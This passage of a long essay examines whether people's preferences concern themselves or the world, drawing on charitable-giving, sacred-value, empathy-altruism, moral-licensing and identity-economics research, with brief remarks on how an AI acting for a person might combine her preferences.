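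People apparently want a decent amount of each of several things in the world. Armstrong remarked in a discussion of his theory that people would think it quite bad if everyone's life became much shorter, if a vicious totalitarian government took over, or if everyone lived in total poverty, even if improvements in the other respects made up for it. Similarly, someone who wants things to go well for each person in a society may judge it by how its poorest members live. Her preference is also about the world, since she may not belong to that society.

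The sum does clearly imply, though, that a donor who wants lives saved, and whose gift is too small to change how many lives the next pound saves, should give it all to the charity that saves the most lives per pound. In 2011 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska published studies in which people did not do this. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025) reports a repeat of those studies with 1,403 Americans. In one question, charity A could save a life for $10,000 and charity B for $12,500, and both helped the same groups of people with the same problems. Participants gave B an average of 19 per cent of their money. In two similar questions they gave the less efficient charity 15 and 13 per cent.

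Participants gave even more, 31 per cent, to a less efficient charity when it ran several projects and the more efficient one put everything into a single project. This is easier to understand, because the single project had a 25 per cent chance of doing no good. When the two charities were equally efficient and there was no mention of failure, participants divided the money about evenly.

Some of these donors may have misunderstood which gift would do the most good. *The many obstacles to effective giving* suggests a test. Information about efficiency should change what people do if they are mistaken, but not if they prefer to give inefficiently. Chan and Feldman's participants had the figures, yet some still thought that dividing the money was efficient. Participants gave the worse charity something in 32 per cent of their answers when asked which division was right or felt best, and in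 28 per cent when asked which was most efficient or would do the most good. This difference of four percentage points is the clearest sign in the study that people knowingly accept a worse result to spread their gifts.

Null (2011), in *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving*, found that people who already gave to charity spread their gifts across charities much more. More than 200 donors divided a gift between a charity they supported and three development charities with similar aims. According to Null's working paper, 70 per cent gave to more than one of the three. Null then raised the match rate for gifts to one charity, so a dollar given to it was worth more. Few donors moved their whole gift there. Most gave that charity a larger share but kept giving to the others, and donors lost matching funds worth 25 per cent of their gifts.

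This is close to the test with the bus route, and the result fits neither of Armstrong's rules. A donor who added up the good done, with constant returns, would have moved everything to the better-matched charity. A donor who kept a minimum would have given that charity a smaller share, because each dollar now went further there. The sum of square roots predicts that a donor would give it a larger share, but not everything.

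Armstrong could reply that the donors' wishes were not purely about the world. In a working paper, Null attributes about two thirds of the inefficient spreading to warm glow, the satisfaction of having given, and the rest to a dislike of risk. In the published version, she calls the evidence for both explanations only suggestive. A 2022 experiment, *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, gives some reason to doubt that risk matters much, since people's attitudes to risk did not reliably predict whether they chose a charity with a certain or an uncertain result. If most of the spreading comes from warm glow, it is partly self-directed and does not contradict Armstrong's prediction. But he would need evidence of warm glow other than the spreading itself, or he could explain away any donor who spread their donations.

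Fairness may be a better explanation in some cases. *The Preference for Distributed Helping* (Sharps and Schroeder, 2019) reports nine experiments with 3,016 people. In one, 99 adults imagined having $100 to give to ten people who each needed $100. Nearly half (48 per cent) gave everyone $10, while 22 per cent gave one person the full amount. In another, 186 adults looked at five real requests for $100 to buy seeds, and 74 per cent said they would give each person $20. Participants rated this equal split 6.3 out of 7 for fairness, and giving everything to one person 3.1. When one person seemed needier than the rest, concentrating the money could feel fairer.

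The total was the same however people divided it, so spreading the money wasted none of it. And $10 may do more for a person who has nothing than for one who already has $90. These experiments add fairness as a motive, which need not involve the donor. If she would be just as pleased to see someone else divide the money evenly, her wish for fairness is about the world. But Sharps and Schroeder expected people to care more about making a fair decision than about how much each person ended up with. A donor like that may want to *be* fair, which is a wish about herself.

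### Values that people refuse to trade

Some preferences about the world don't seem to trade off at all. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members must not compare it with ordinary goods. Exchanging such a value for money is a taboo trade-off.

They first recruited 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists, and asked them about things people might buy and sell. Routine purchases such as food and house cleaning scored an average of 2.68 on a seven-point index of moral outrage. Taboo ones, including votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan, scored 4.48. The libertarians expressed little outrage at any of them.

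In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 5.41 if he chose the equipment and salaries and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. Even when he saved Johnny, people were angrier if he had thought for a long time (3.43) than if he had decided quickly (1.51). When he had to choose between Johnny and another sick child, people were angrier if he decided quickly.

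The wish for Johnny to live is as clearly about the world as the traveller's wish for the stranger to recover. A sum could explain why participants wanted Robert to save Johnny, by giving a child's life a very large weight. But it could not explain why they minded Robert thinking about it, since a sum requires weighing things up. A smooth minimum doesn't explain it either, because it would give the hospital's other needs more influence the longer they went unmet. The participants seem to have wanted money to count only after the child was safe, a strict priority that neither of Armstrong's formulas allows.

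But the refusal to trade may be partly about oneself. Tetlock and colleagues argue that someone who puts a price on her children or friendships disqualifies herself as a parent or friend, and that the longer she considers the offer, the more she compromises her "moral identity". In their first experiment, they asked students to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were keener to help if they had already read about the taboo trades (5.68 and 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.35 and 4.48). They may have felt dirty and wanted to prove their decency, or they may have come to see the proposal as a greater threat to children. Only the first motive is about oneself, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that the results fit either explanation.

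Tetlock and colleagues also warn that people may say a value is beyond price and then act otherwise. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019), 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate also made strong declarations, rating their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for their sacred values and 3.8 for other values. Nearly all of their sacred values were still sacred to them six months later. A 2026 review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, concludes that people apply rules to sacred values rather than weighing costs and benefits, but it cautions that the most direct brain-scan evidence comes from people chosen for their extreme views. Most people may be more willing to compromise on their sacred values.

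### Preferences about oneself that people give up

If Armstrong is right, preferences about oneself should be hard to abandon. There is less research on this. Tetlock and colleagues list work versus leisure among the trade-offs people have to make all the time, and nobody is outraged when a nurse gives up a free evening for an extra shift. But this only shows that people accept her trading some of her leisure. She would probably object to losing all of it, as Armstrong would object to never reading again.

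Other cases fit his prediction less well. A woman who wants to learn Portuguese and Italian, two preferences about herself, may happily drop whichever turns out to be harder. A smooth minimum would have her learn half of each language, which might please her less than speaking one of them well.

Armstrong might say that speaking a language is not part of her identity, because by "personal identity" he means the sort of being a person wants to be. That would limit his prediction to a small group of self-directed preferences. It would also mean that her wish fits neither of his two categories.

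Even preferences about what sort of person to be don't always call for balance. A school-leaver may want to be both a surgeon and a concert pianist. She can't train properly for both, and dividing her time evenly would probably make her neither. She would be right to give one up, even though it matters to her and she may regret it for the rest of her life. Generosity and reading are different because a person can fit a satisfying amount of both into an ordinary week.

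### Subject matter and rule of combination

Armstrong partly concedes the point when he calls the way people want to combine their preferences "the real distinction". He suggests asking people whether each of their preferences should go into the sum or the smooth minimum, and he expects their meta-preferences to change the rules. He compares his two formulas to the wheels, cockpit and motor he might give an AI as a starting point for designing a racing car.

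Preferences can then be divided by what they are about or by how people want to combine them. The examples so far suggest that these two divisions cut across each other.

| | One may go to nothing | Some of each must remain | No trade allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World-directed** | A small donor's wishes to reduce extinction risk and poverty | Wanting people to have long lives, freedom and prosperity | Wanting a child to live, whatever it costs |
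| **Self-directed** | Wanting to learn Portuguese and wanting to learn Italian | Wanting to be generous and wanting to read | Wanting never to put a price on a friendship |

If we can ask people how they want to combine two preferences, we don't need to know what the preferences are about. When we can't ask, we could guess from their subject matter. This may work fairly well for an ordinary person, because a preference about oneself usually goes unmet if its holder neglects it, while other people may satisfy a neglected preference about the world. But this depends on one person controlling little of the world. A powerful AI system acting for her might control much more, and if it simply added up her preferences about the world, it could leave one of them completely unsatisfied.

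## Is moral motivation about others or about being good?

A student who offers to spend time with a lonely classmate may want the classmate to have company, which is a preference about the world. She may instead want to be a helpful person, which is a preference about herself, or she may want both. Her offer looks the same in every case. Psychologists have spent decades trying to separate these motives with experiments, mostly using a method that Daniel Batson developed at the University of Kansas.

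### Giving people a way out

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase someone else's welfare, and egoism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase one's own. An ultimate goal is one that a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

They illustrate the method with an office story. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. Then she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank now knows that she wanted the concert, because she lost interest in him once she could go without him. In the same way, an experimenter can find out why people help by letting some of them get a suspected benefit without helping.

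One suspected benefit of helping is relief. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and a person can end that unpleasantness by helping or by leaving. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes how Batson's team used this in the "Elaine experiment". Women watched on a monitor as Elaine, a fictional student, received uncomfortable electric shocks. To vary their empathy, the experimenters told some of them that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own and told others that they were very different. Elaine was especially sensitive to the shocks, and each woman could offer to take them in her place. If they refused, some could leave (easy escape), while the others had to stay and watch (difficult escape).

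If people help only to end their own distress, fewer should help when they can leave, however much empathy they feel. But if empathy makes them want Elaine to be better off, leaving is no use to them, because she will still get the shocks. In that case only people who feel little empathy and can leave easily should tend to refuse. The team published these results in 1981, with 11 women in each group:

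| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Low empathy** (Elaine is different) | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| **High empathy** (Elaine is similar) | 91% helped | 82% helped |

Given an easy escape, most of the women who felt little for Elaine took it, but hardly any of the others did. The groups were tiny, but Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments. Easy escape reduced helping among people who felt mainly anxious or upset rather than sympathetic and compassionate.

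Leaving the room might not bring relief if a woman expects to keep thinking about Elaine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this objection and notes that a later experiment designed to answer it favoured Batson's view.

### Guilt, pride and sadness

Someone who walks out on Elaine may also feel guilty, or worry about what the experimenter thinks of her. Perhaps empathy makes people expect more blame, from themselves or others, if they refuse to help. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and others tested whether the fear of other people's blame explains the helping by giving women a chance to befriend a lonely student. Even among women who believed that nobody would ever know if they refused, those who felt more empathy helped more.

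Guilt is harder to remove, so Batson's team gave people excuses not to help. In one experiment, a pledge form showed either that five of the seven people asked earlier had agreed to help a young woman or that only two had. People with low empathy helped less when most others had refused, but people with high empathy helped about as readily either way.

In another version, volunteers could take another student's shocks only if they first passed a qualifying test. Some heard that most students passed and others that most failed. Anyone who just wanted a clear conscience could volunteer for the difficult test and make little effort. When they thought the standard was difficult, people with low empathy did worse, while people with high empathy did better, as one would expect if they wanted the other student to be spared.

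Pride is the benefit that matters most here, because someone who wants to be a helpful person has to do the helping herself. In another experiment, people expected a chance to save someone from electric shocks without sacrifice or risk to themselves. Some then learned that, by chance, they would not get to help, and some also learned that, again by chance, the other person no longer faced any shocks. Those with high empathy felt better when the other person escaped the shocks, even if they had lost the chance to help.

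This is nearly the same question that separated Armstrong's wishes about black holes, whether the result would satisfy him if somebody else brought it about. It apparently did satisfy the people with high empathy. A weakness of the experiment is that helping would have required no sacrifice. Helping therefore offered little opportunity to be generous, so people who wanted to be generous did not lose much when the chance to help disappeared.

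They might still have wanted the joy of seeing the other person's relief, which doesn't depend on who does the helping. To test for this, Batson's team let people choose between hearing again from a person in need and hearing from somebody new, after telling them that the first person had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of being much better by then. If people wanted that joy, they should have chosen the first person more often as the odds improved. People with high empathy chose that person more often than those with low empathy, but better odds did not make them more likely to do so.

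The psychologist Robert Cialdini suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better. If so, people who expect something else to lift their mood should have less reason to help. Cialdini and a colleague reported some support for this but admitted it was weak, while Batson's team found that high-empathy people still helped. Batson and Shaw concluded that the sadness explanation was probably wrong, but added that they might be mistaken.

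### How well has the evidence lasted?

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, objected that Batson had ruled out egoistic motives one at a time, in different situations. Guilt might explain helping in one experiment and sadness in another. Showing that sadness did not matter where guilt was at work would not rule out egoism in either. (Their own proposal, that empathy signals a sense of oneness with the other person, is mainly relevant to close relationships.)

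The objection is logically correct, but it makes egoism much less simple. An egoist must propose a different hidden benefit for each experiment, and each benefit must happen to produce the same results as concern for the other person would.

More recent work has raised the separate problem of whether experimenters increased anyone's empathy. Many of them asked one group to imagine how the victim felt and another to stay objective. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, analysed 177 results from 85 papers. Compared with giving no instructions, asking people to stay objective lowered their empathic concern, but asking them to imagine the victim's feelings did not significantly raise it. Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025) reported a similar result in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*.

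This partly helps Batson's case, because his "high empathy" groups may have been responding as people ordinarily do to one person in trouble. But it also means that the unusual participants were those told to be detached, and they may have taken the instruction as permission not to help.

*Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024) repeated the experiment with the lonely student on 280 undergraduates. Neither the empathy instructions nor the secrecy of the decision significantly changed how much people helped. Students who felt more empathy did help more, and the researchers call this a partly successful replication. That seems generous, because kind people may both feel more empathy and help more, so the correlation doesn't show that empathy produces the wish to help. Showing that would require the empathy instructions to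 increase helping, and they had no significant effect.

Experiments with money disagree too. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* found that a standard perspective-taking exercise did not change how much players gave in this game. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, players gave away over 70 per cent of their money after an empathy exercise involving recipients they saw suffering. Seeing somebody in pain may increase generosity more than trying to imagine a stranger's point of view.

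The evidence that some people want others to be better off is therefore stronger than the evidence that experimenters can reliably induce this wish. But we can infer little from it about how common the wish is. The philosopher Gregory Kavka suggested that people rarely act unselfishly, and that when they do, it is typically because the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or because they are helping friends, family or favourite causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this plausible, and nothing in Batson's experiments contradicts it.

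### Four motives

Batson and Shaw already thought in 1991 that some motives for helping were neither egoistic nor altruistic. Somebody may help a victim of injustice because she wants to uphold a principle of justice. The help may benefit the victim and perhaps the helper, but neither benefit is her ultimate goal. In 1994 Batson set out four motives: egoism, altruism, collectivism, which aims at the welfare of a group, and principlism, which aims at upholding a moral principle.

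Suppose a woman spends her Saturday filling sandbags to protect her village from a flood. She could be doing it for any of the four reasons, and they differ in whether she would be satisfied if her neighbours did the work without her.

| Motive | What she ultimately wants | Would it satisfy her if others did all the work? |
|---|---|---|
| **Egoism** | To feel proud of herself | No |
| **Altruism** | The old man next door to be safe | Yes |
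| **Collectivism** | The village to come through the flood | Yes, unless she wants to be part of the effort |
| **Principlism** | Everyone to do a fair share | No, because she would not have done hers |

Pride and fairness both require her to turn up, but only pride is for her own benefit. An egoist who cared only about keeping her own house dry would gladly let her neighbours do the work. So Batson's division between egoism and other motives differs from the division between preferences about oneself and preferences about the world.

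The preference for fair shares is the hardest to classify because it covers both what the woman does and what everyone else does. She might see no point in doing her share if nobody else did. Her preference then wouldn't divide into a self-directed wish to do her share and a separate, world-directed wish that others do theirs. Like the daughter who wants her family to sing together, she would have one preference that belongs to both kinds.

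Batson and Shaw hold that no single motive can be both egoistic and altruistic. They argue that someone who seeks to benefit both herself and another person has two ultimate goals, and that each ultimate goal defines a separate motive. The separation therefore follows from how they count motives, not from evidence about people. They acknowledge that this rule applies only while a person sees herself and the other as distinct.

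### Morality as part of oneself

Batson treated the wish to see oneself as a good person as egoistic, one more reward that helping might bring. Other psychologists have studied this wish in its own right. In 2002 Karl Aquino and Americus Reed published a questionnaire on moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of who she is. Respondents read a list of nine traits, including caring, fair, generous and honest, and picture someone who has them. The private part of the questionnaire, internalization, measures how central these traits are to the respondent's sense of self. The public part, symbolization, measures how much her clothes, hobbies and other activities show these traits to others.

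People who score higher on measures of moral identity behave somewhat better. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in how people behave.

A high score on the questionnaire does not show what a person wants, because different motives can lead to the same score. A nurse who says that being caring is an important part of who she is may look after patients to live up to this picture of herself. Or she may want her patients to recover, notice that she has wanted such things all her life, and describe herself accordingly.

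In McCauley and colleagues' study, some students believed that nobody would find out whether they had volunteered. Students who scored higher on symbolization volunteered more only when others would know, which suggests that they wanted to avoid disapproval. Students who strongly agreed that one should help people in need tended to volunteer even in secret. Internalization, which sounds most like wanting to be good, did not reliably predict volunteering.

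Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied which changes make somebody seem like a different person. In experiments published in 2014, participants read about changes caused by, for example, a brain transplant or a pill. Participants thought that losing one's moral character changed a person more than losing memories or the ability to recognise objects. A year later, Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of patients with neurodegenerative diseases. Relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become a stranger when the patient's moral traits had changed, while memory loss made little difference.

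These results suggest that morality would have a large place among Armstrong's identity preferences. But they are mostly about how people see others. If a wife feels that her husband is no longer himself now that he has become cruel, it does not follow that he was kind in order to remain himself.

### Doing enough good

If people want to be good, and not only for good things to happen, one good deed might make the next seem less necessary. A woman who gives blood in the morning has shown that she is generous, and may feel free to ignore a charity collector in the afternoon. If she only wanted people to be better off, having given blood would be no reason to refuse, since the people the charity helps need the money just as much as before. Psychologists call this effect moral licensing. Armstrong's smooth minimum predicts roughly the same effect, because a preference that is already well satisfied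 counts for less.

In a 2009 study, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin had 46 students write a story about themselves using positive words such as "caring" and "generous", negative words such as "greedy" and "mean", or neutral words. The students could then pledge up to $10 to charity. Those who had used positive words pledged $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $5.30 for negative ones.

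Estimates of the effect have shrunk since then. In 2014 Irene Blanken and colleagues reported three failed attempts to replicate findings from that paper. Their analysis of 91 studies the following year still found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed those studies to correct for the likelihood that journals had published the successes and not the failures. One correction reduced the estimated effect to 0.18, and another removed it altogether.

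A newer analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, covering more than 100 experiments, may explain the inconsistency. They found a substantial licensing effect, around 0.6, when somebody observed the first good deed, but only a little over 0.1 when nobody did. So people seem to ease off once they have impressed someone. There is much less evidence that they ease off because they privately feel they have been good enough. If that is right, most licensing comes from a wish for other people's good opinion, like the teacher's wish for respect, which was already hard to classify.

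### The coin that nearly always came up right

Batson also looked for people who want to seem moral without giving anything up, which he called moral hypocrisy. In a 1997 experiment, each of 20 students assigned one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a second student. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and had no reward. The experimenters told the students that the second student, who did not exist, would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. They also suggested that most people considered a coin toss the fairest method, and provided a coin.

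Ten students went off alone and tossed the coin, and ten did not toss it. In each group, nine took the better task. A fair coin would give the better task to at least nine of the ten who tossed it only about 1 per cent of the time. Yet the students who had tossed the coin rated their decision as more moral than the others rated theirs.

A student who wanted the other to do well could have given away the better task, and one who wanted to *be* fair would have followed the coin. The students who tossed it and ignored the result wanted neither enough to give up the raffle tickets, but they apparently wanted to feel or look fair. In a 1999 follow-up, Batson's team put some students in front of a mirror, and those who tossed the coin then took the better task only about half the time. That experiment was also small, but it suggests that being reminded of themselves made it harder for the students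 to ignore the gap between what they did and what they thought was right.

Ten coin tosses are not much evidence, and larger studies are more encouraging. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 people reported the result of a private coin toss, die roll or similar event and could earn more by lying. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and his colleagues tested many explanations and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Telling the truth about a die roll usually helps nobody in particular, so these results are some of the best evidence that people want to be good as well as wanting others to do well.

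### Two motives or one?

Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, argues against the cynical view that wanting others to do well is just wanting to feel good about oneself. He discusses a story in which Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to pull some piglets out of the mud. Lincoln insists that he was being selfish, since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg replies that leaving the piglets would not have disturbed Lincoln if he had cared nothing for them, so his peace of mind depended on wanting something else.

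That is a good answer to the claim that Lincoln wanted only peace of mind, but his other desire may have been to do the right thing rather than to see the pigs safe. That desire is not selfish, but it is about himself, and he could have felt guilty for failing to act on it even if another passenger had rescued the pigs.

If somebody else rescues the pigs first, a person who wants them to be safe will be glad, while one who wants to be their rescuer will be a little disappointed. Most people probably have both motives. The high-empathy students in Batson's experiments mainly seemed to want the other person to be spared, while many of the low-empathy students were content with a good excuse not to help. In the study of the lonely student, only some people's helping depended on who would know.

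The motives are also connected conceptually, so no experiment could fully separate them. A kind person wants other people to do well for their own sake. Wanting to be kind is therefore a meta-preference, because it includes wanting to have certain preferences about the world. Someone who cared only about being kind, and not about other people, would not be kind, and his preference about himself would go unsatisfied.

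## What does the economics of identity show?

Economists have expressed mixed motives as formulas. A woman who gives to a food bank may care both how many meals it serves and that she helped pay for them, and an economist can give each concern its own term in the formula. If the terms correspond to two kinds of preference, they should help predict what people do with their money.

### The total and the gift

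*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) describes a donor's satisfaction as *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*), where *x* is what she spends on herself, *G* is the total that everyone gives to the cause, and *g* is her own gift. Her gift therefore counts twice, once as part of the total and once by itself. A pure altruist cares only about *x* and *G*. Someone who gives purely for the warm glow cares only about *x* and *g*, and an impure altruist cares about all three.

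We can tell these people apart by seeing how they respond when the government funds the same cause. Suppose a woman with an income of 100 gives 10 to a food bank, and other people give it 50. The government then taxes her 4 and gives the money to the food bank. If she cares only about the total the food bank receives, she cuts her gift to 6, which leaves both that total and her own spending unchanged. Economists call this complete crowding out. If she cares only about her own gift and likes to give away a tenth of her income, she gives 9.60, a tenth of the 96 she has left after the tax.

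| What she cares about, besides her own spending | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Food bank's total after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Her own gift | 10 | 9.60 | 63.60 |

This is the monetary version of the question about Armstrong and the black holes, which was whether it would satisfy him if somebody else got the result. It could also provide evidence of warm glow beyond the way donors spread their gifts, which Null's study lacked.

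*An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* cites a 1991 review which found that a dollar of government spending reduced real donors' gifts by only half a cent to 35 cents. In laboratory experiments, the reduction was often around 70 cents. One reason for the difference may be that people don't notice what their taxes pay for. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and a colleague gave students either $18, with $2 going to a charity, or $15, with $5 going to the charity, and let them add to the charity's share. The students who started with $15 gave $3 less of their own money than the others when the researchers described the charity's share as a tax on an original $20, but no less when the researchers did not mention a tax.

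The sums of money were identical in both versions, so a student who cared only about the total should have given the same amount in each. Apparently people can get a warm glow from a tax if they think of the money as their own. This suggests that whether a preference is about the world or about oneself can depend on wording, although the wording here may have changed what the students thought they had already done.

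### Giving when it makes no difference

Crumpler and Grossman tried to isolate warm glow by fixing the total. Each student chose a charity, and the experimenter promised it $10. The student then received $10 to divide between herself and the charity, but every dollar she gave reduced the experimenter's gift by a dollar. The charity got $10 whatever she did. (In one session both amounts were $15.)

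A pure altruist would keep everything, because giving would not change the charity's total. Among the 102 students who showed that they understood this, 57 per cent gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of the money. In comparable experiments where gifts did help the charity, people gave between 30 and 50 per cent of the money. In later sessions, students took a short quiz just before deciding, to reinforce that gifts would not change the total. The share who gave fell from 77 to 51 per cent, but the average gift stayed at about a fifth.

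The gifts in this design did help the experimenter, who had to pay less. Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge that students may have given out of kindness to him, or because they thought he wanted them to. Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos later let people give money directly to the experimenters, and found that people gave them about as much as they gave to a charity whose total was fixed. So Crumpler and Grossman's experiment shows that people give for reasons other than the charity's income, but not that the reason is a warm glow.

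*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) found a problem with the tax test as well. The woman who gives away a tenth of her income barely reacts to the tax. But someone who cares only about her own gift, and likes to give away 80 per cent of her money, will cut her gift by 80 cents for each dollar of tax because she has a dollar less to divide, so she looks very like an altruist. Infinitely many mixtures of altruism and warm glow would produce the same 80-cent cut.

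To solve this, they measured crowding out twice. They matched each of 85 students with a child whose home had burned down. The student could give money for books, which the Red Cross would take to the child. A foundation also gave a fixed amount, and nobody else gave the child books. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and the student's own money fell from $46 to $40, crowding out was 97 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34 and the student's money again fell from $46 to $40, crowding out was 82 per cent.

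The first few books matter a lot to a child who has none, so a student who cares about the child will replace whatever the foundation doesn't give. Once the child has a shelf of books, another one matters less, but the student can still enjoy giving it. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimate that once others had given about $62, a student with $40 would give only for the warm glow. Her preferences would be the same as before, but her concern for the child would no longer affect what she did. This may partly explain why warm glow seemed to matter so much to Null's donors, who were giving to large charities.

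Overall, the students' concern for the child far outweighed the warm glow, with estimated weights of 0.594 and 0.021. Classified individually, 37 students appeared to be pure altruists, 33 appeared to have both motives, and 8 appeared to give only for the warm glow. Each classification is based on just six choices, so the exact counts are not very reliable. The fall in crowding out is also only modest evidence, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The students were also helping a child in an emergency, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues warn that people who give to their old university may have quite different motives.

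Even where the term for one's own gift matters, it could reflect several motives. Andreoni's list includes social pressure, guilt and sympathy as well as a desire for a warm glow. A man who feels guilty unless he gives away a tenth of his income and a woman who loves being thanked would both have a large *g* term. The experiments therefore separate caring about a result from caring about one's part in it, but they don't show which aspect of their part people care about.

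### When other people's behaviour affects one's identity

In Andreoni's model, the donor has complete control over the thing she cares about for its own sake, which is her gift. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, make a person's identity depend on other people as well. Their formula for a person's satisfaction is *U*(*a*, *b*, *I*), where *a* is what she does, *b* is what others do, and *I* is her identity or self-image. Identity has a formula of its own:

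*I*(*a*, *b*; *c*, *e*, *P*)

Here *c* stands for the social categories to which she assigns herself and others, such as "woman" or "lawyer", *e* for her own characteristics, and *P* for the prescriptions for how people in each category should look and behave. Other people's actions may therefore change both what she has and what she can think of herself.

Akerlof and Kranton illustrate this with a carpenter called Paul, whose firm hires its first female carpenter, Christine. On her first day, Paul and two other men bait and tease her until she can hardly work. We can put invented numbers into their model to see how this might happen. Suppose the job is worth 10 to Christine, and any other job open to her is worth nothing. She loses 4 because she grew up thinking of carpentry as men's work. Paul loses 5 because working beside her makes him feel less of a man. If he torments her, he restores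 his self-image but loses 2 in doing so, and she loses another 8.

Once Christine takes the job, Paul harasses her because doing so cuts his loss from 5 to 2. She ends up with 10 − 4 − 8, or −2, and if she foresees this she will not apply. A fine of more than 3 would deter Paul. Christine would then take the job and gain 6, while Paul would lose 5. Akerlof and Kranton point out that no policy can protect both Paul from Christine's choice and Christine from Paul's reaction.

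Paul wants to be a man doing a man's job. That sounds like a preference about himself, but he cannot satisfy it without controlling what Christine does. It is also unclear whether he has this preference. When Akerlof and Kranton described the case to people in 70 Californian households, 84 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that Paul felt less masculine when a woman did the same job. But 77 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that he believed it was wrong for women to do men's jobs. Only 36 per cent thought he was afraid for his wages.

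If Paul thinks it is wrong for women to be carpenters, he has an external preference in Dworkin's sense, and he should also object to a female carpenter in a town he will never visit. If he only feels less masculine, he may not care about her. In the model, either motive would give him the same loss of 5 when Christine arrives. Akerlof may not have wanted to separate them. In an interview for *Adding social norms to the usual methodology mix*, he said that people have strong views about what their friends and relatives should do, as well as what they should do themselves, and that economists' utility functions leave these views out.

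Akerlof and Kranton's best statistical evidence concerns housework. If couples divided their work efficiently, whoever did less paid work would do more at home. In American survey data from 1983 to 1992, men who did all of a couple's paid work did about 10 per cent of the housework. As their share of the paid work fell, their share of the housework rose, but its average never exceeded 37 per cent. An identity term would explain this if men lose some of their self-image by doing "women's work". But Akerlof and Kranton inferred that loss from the pattern it is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it. Men who simply dislike housework and can avoid it would produce the same pattern.

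Betting on football gives a cleaner test, because a fan's bet doesn't affect the match. *Identity and Economic Incentives*, by Dimant, Donkor and colleagues, reports field experiments in Kenya and the UK in which people could bet on teams they supported, hated or didn't care about. On average, people valued winnings from a result against their loyalties at 16 to 26 per cent less than their real worth. Loyalty also made their predictions too optimistic, but this discount was separate from that effect.

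A fan who refuses a good bet against his own team can't be trying to help it win. He seems not to want to be someone who profits from its defeat, which is a preference about himself. Or he may expect to be too miserable after a defeat to enjoy the money. Either way, his refusal stems from wanting his team to win, which is a preference about the world.

### Favouring one's own group

People can behave like this without a lifelong loyalty. Akerlof and Kranton describe experiments in which researchers randomly divided people into groups with meaningless labels, such as "odd" and "even". People gave larger rewards to those who shared their label, even when the choice was anonymous and didn't affect their own earnings.

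In 2009 Yan Chen and Sherry Li measured how group membership changes people's concern for each other. They divided participants according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants who earned more than their partner showed 47 per cent more concern for the partner if both were in the same group. Those who earned less showed 93 per cent less envy if the partner was from their own group. But people differ a great deal in how much group membership affects them. In 2020 Rachel Kranton and colleagues compared groups based on politics with groups based on trivial tastes. Some participants favoured their own side in both cases, while others treated everyone the same.

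A participant who gives more to a fellow admirer of Klee affects only how much money other people get. Her preference is about the world, but she has it because of the other person's relation to her, which makes it self-referential in Broad's sense. It could also be about herself, if she wants to be loyal. To find out, we would need to know whether she would be equally pleased if the computer had given her partner the money, which these experiments were not designed to test.

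Chen and Li found that belonging to a group changed how much people cared about the other person's money. This also doesn't look like an extra satisfaction added to their concern for others. If identity works this way, we cannot remove it from a person's preferences without changing her preferences about the world.

### Actions as evidence about oneself

In Akerlof and Kranton's model, people lose something when they depart from what they are supposed to be. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed a different theory in a series of papers beginning in 2002, in which people are unsure what they are like and judge themselves partly by what they do. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews the experiments that have followed.

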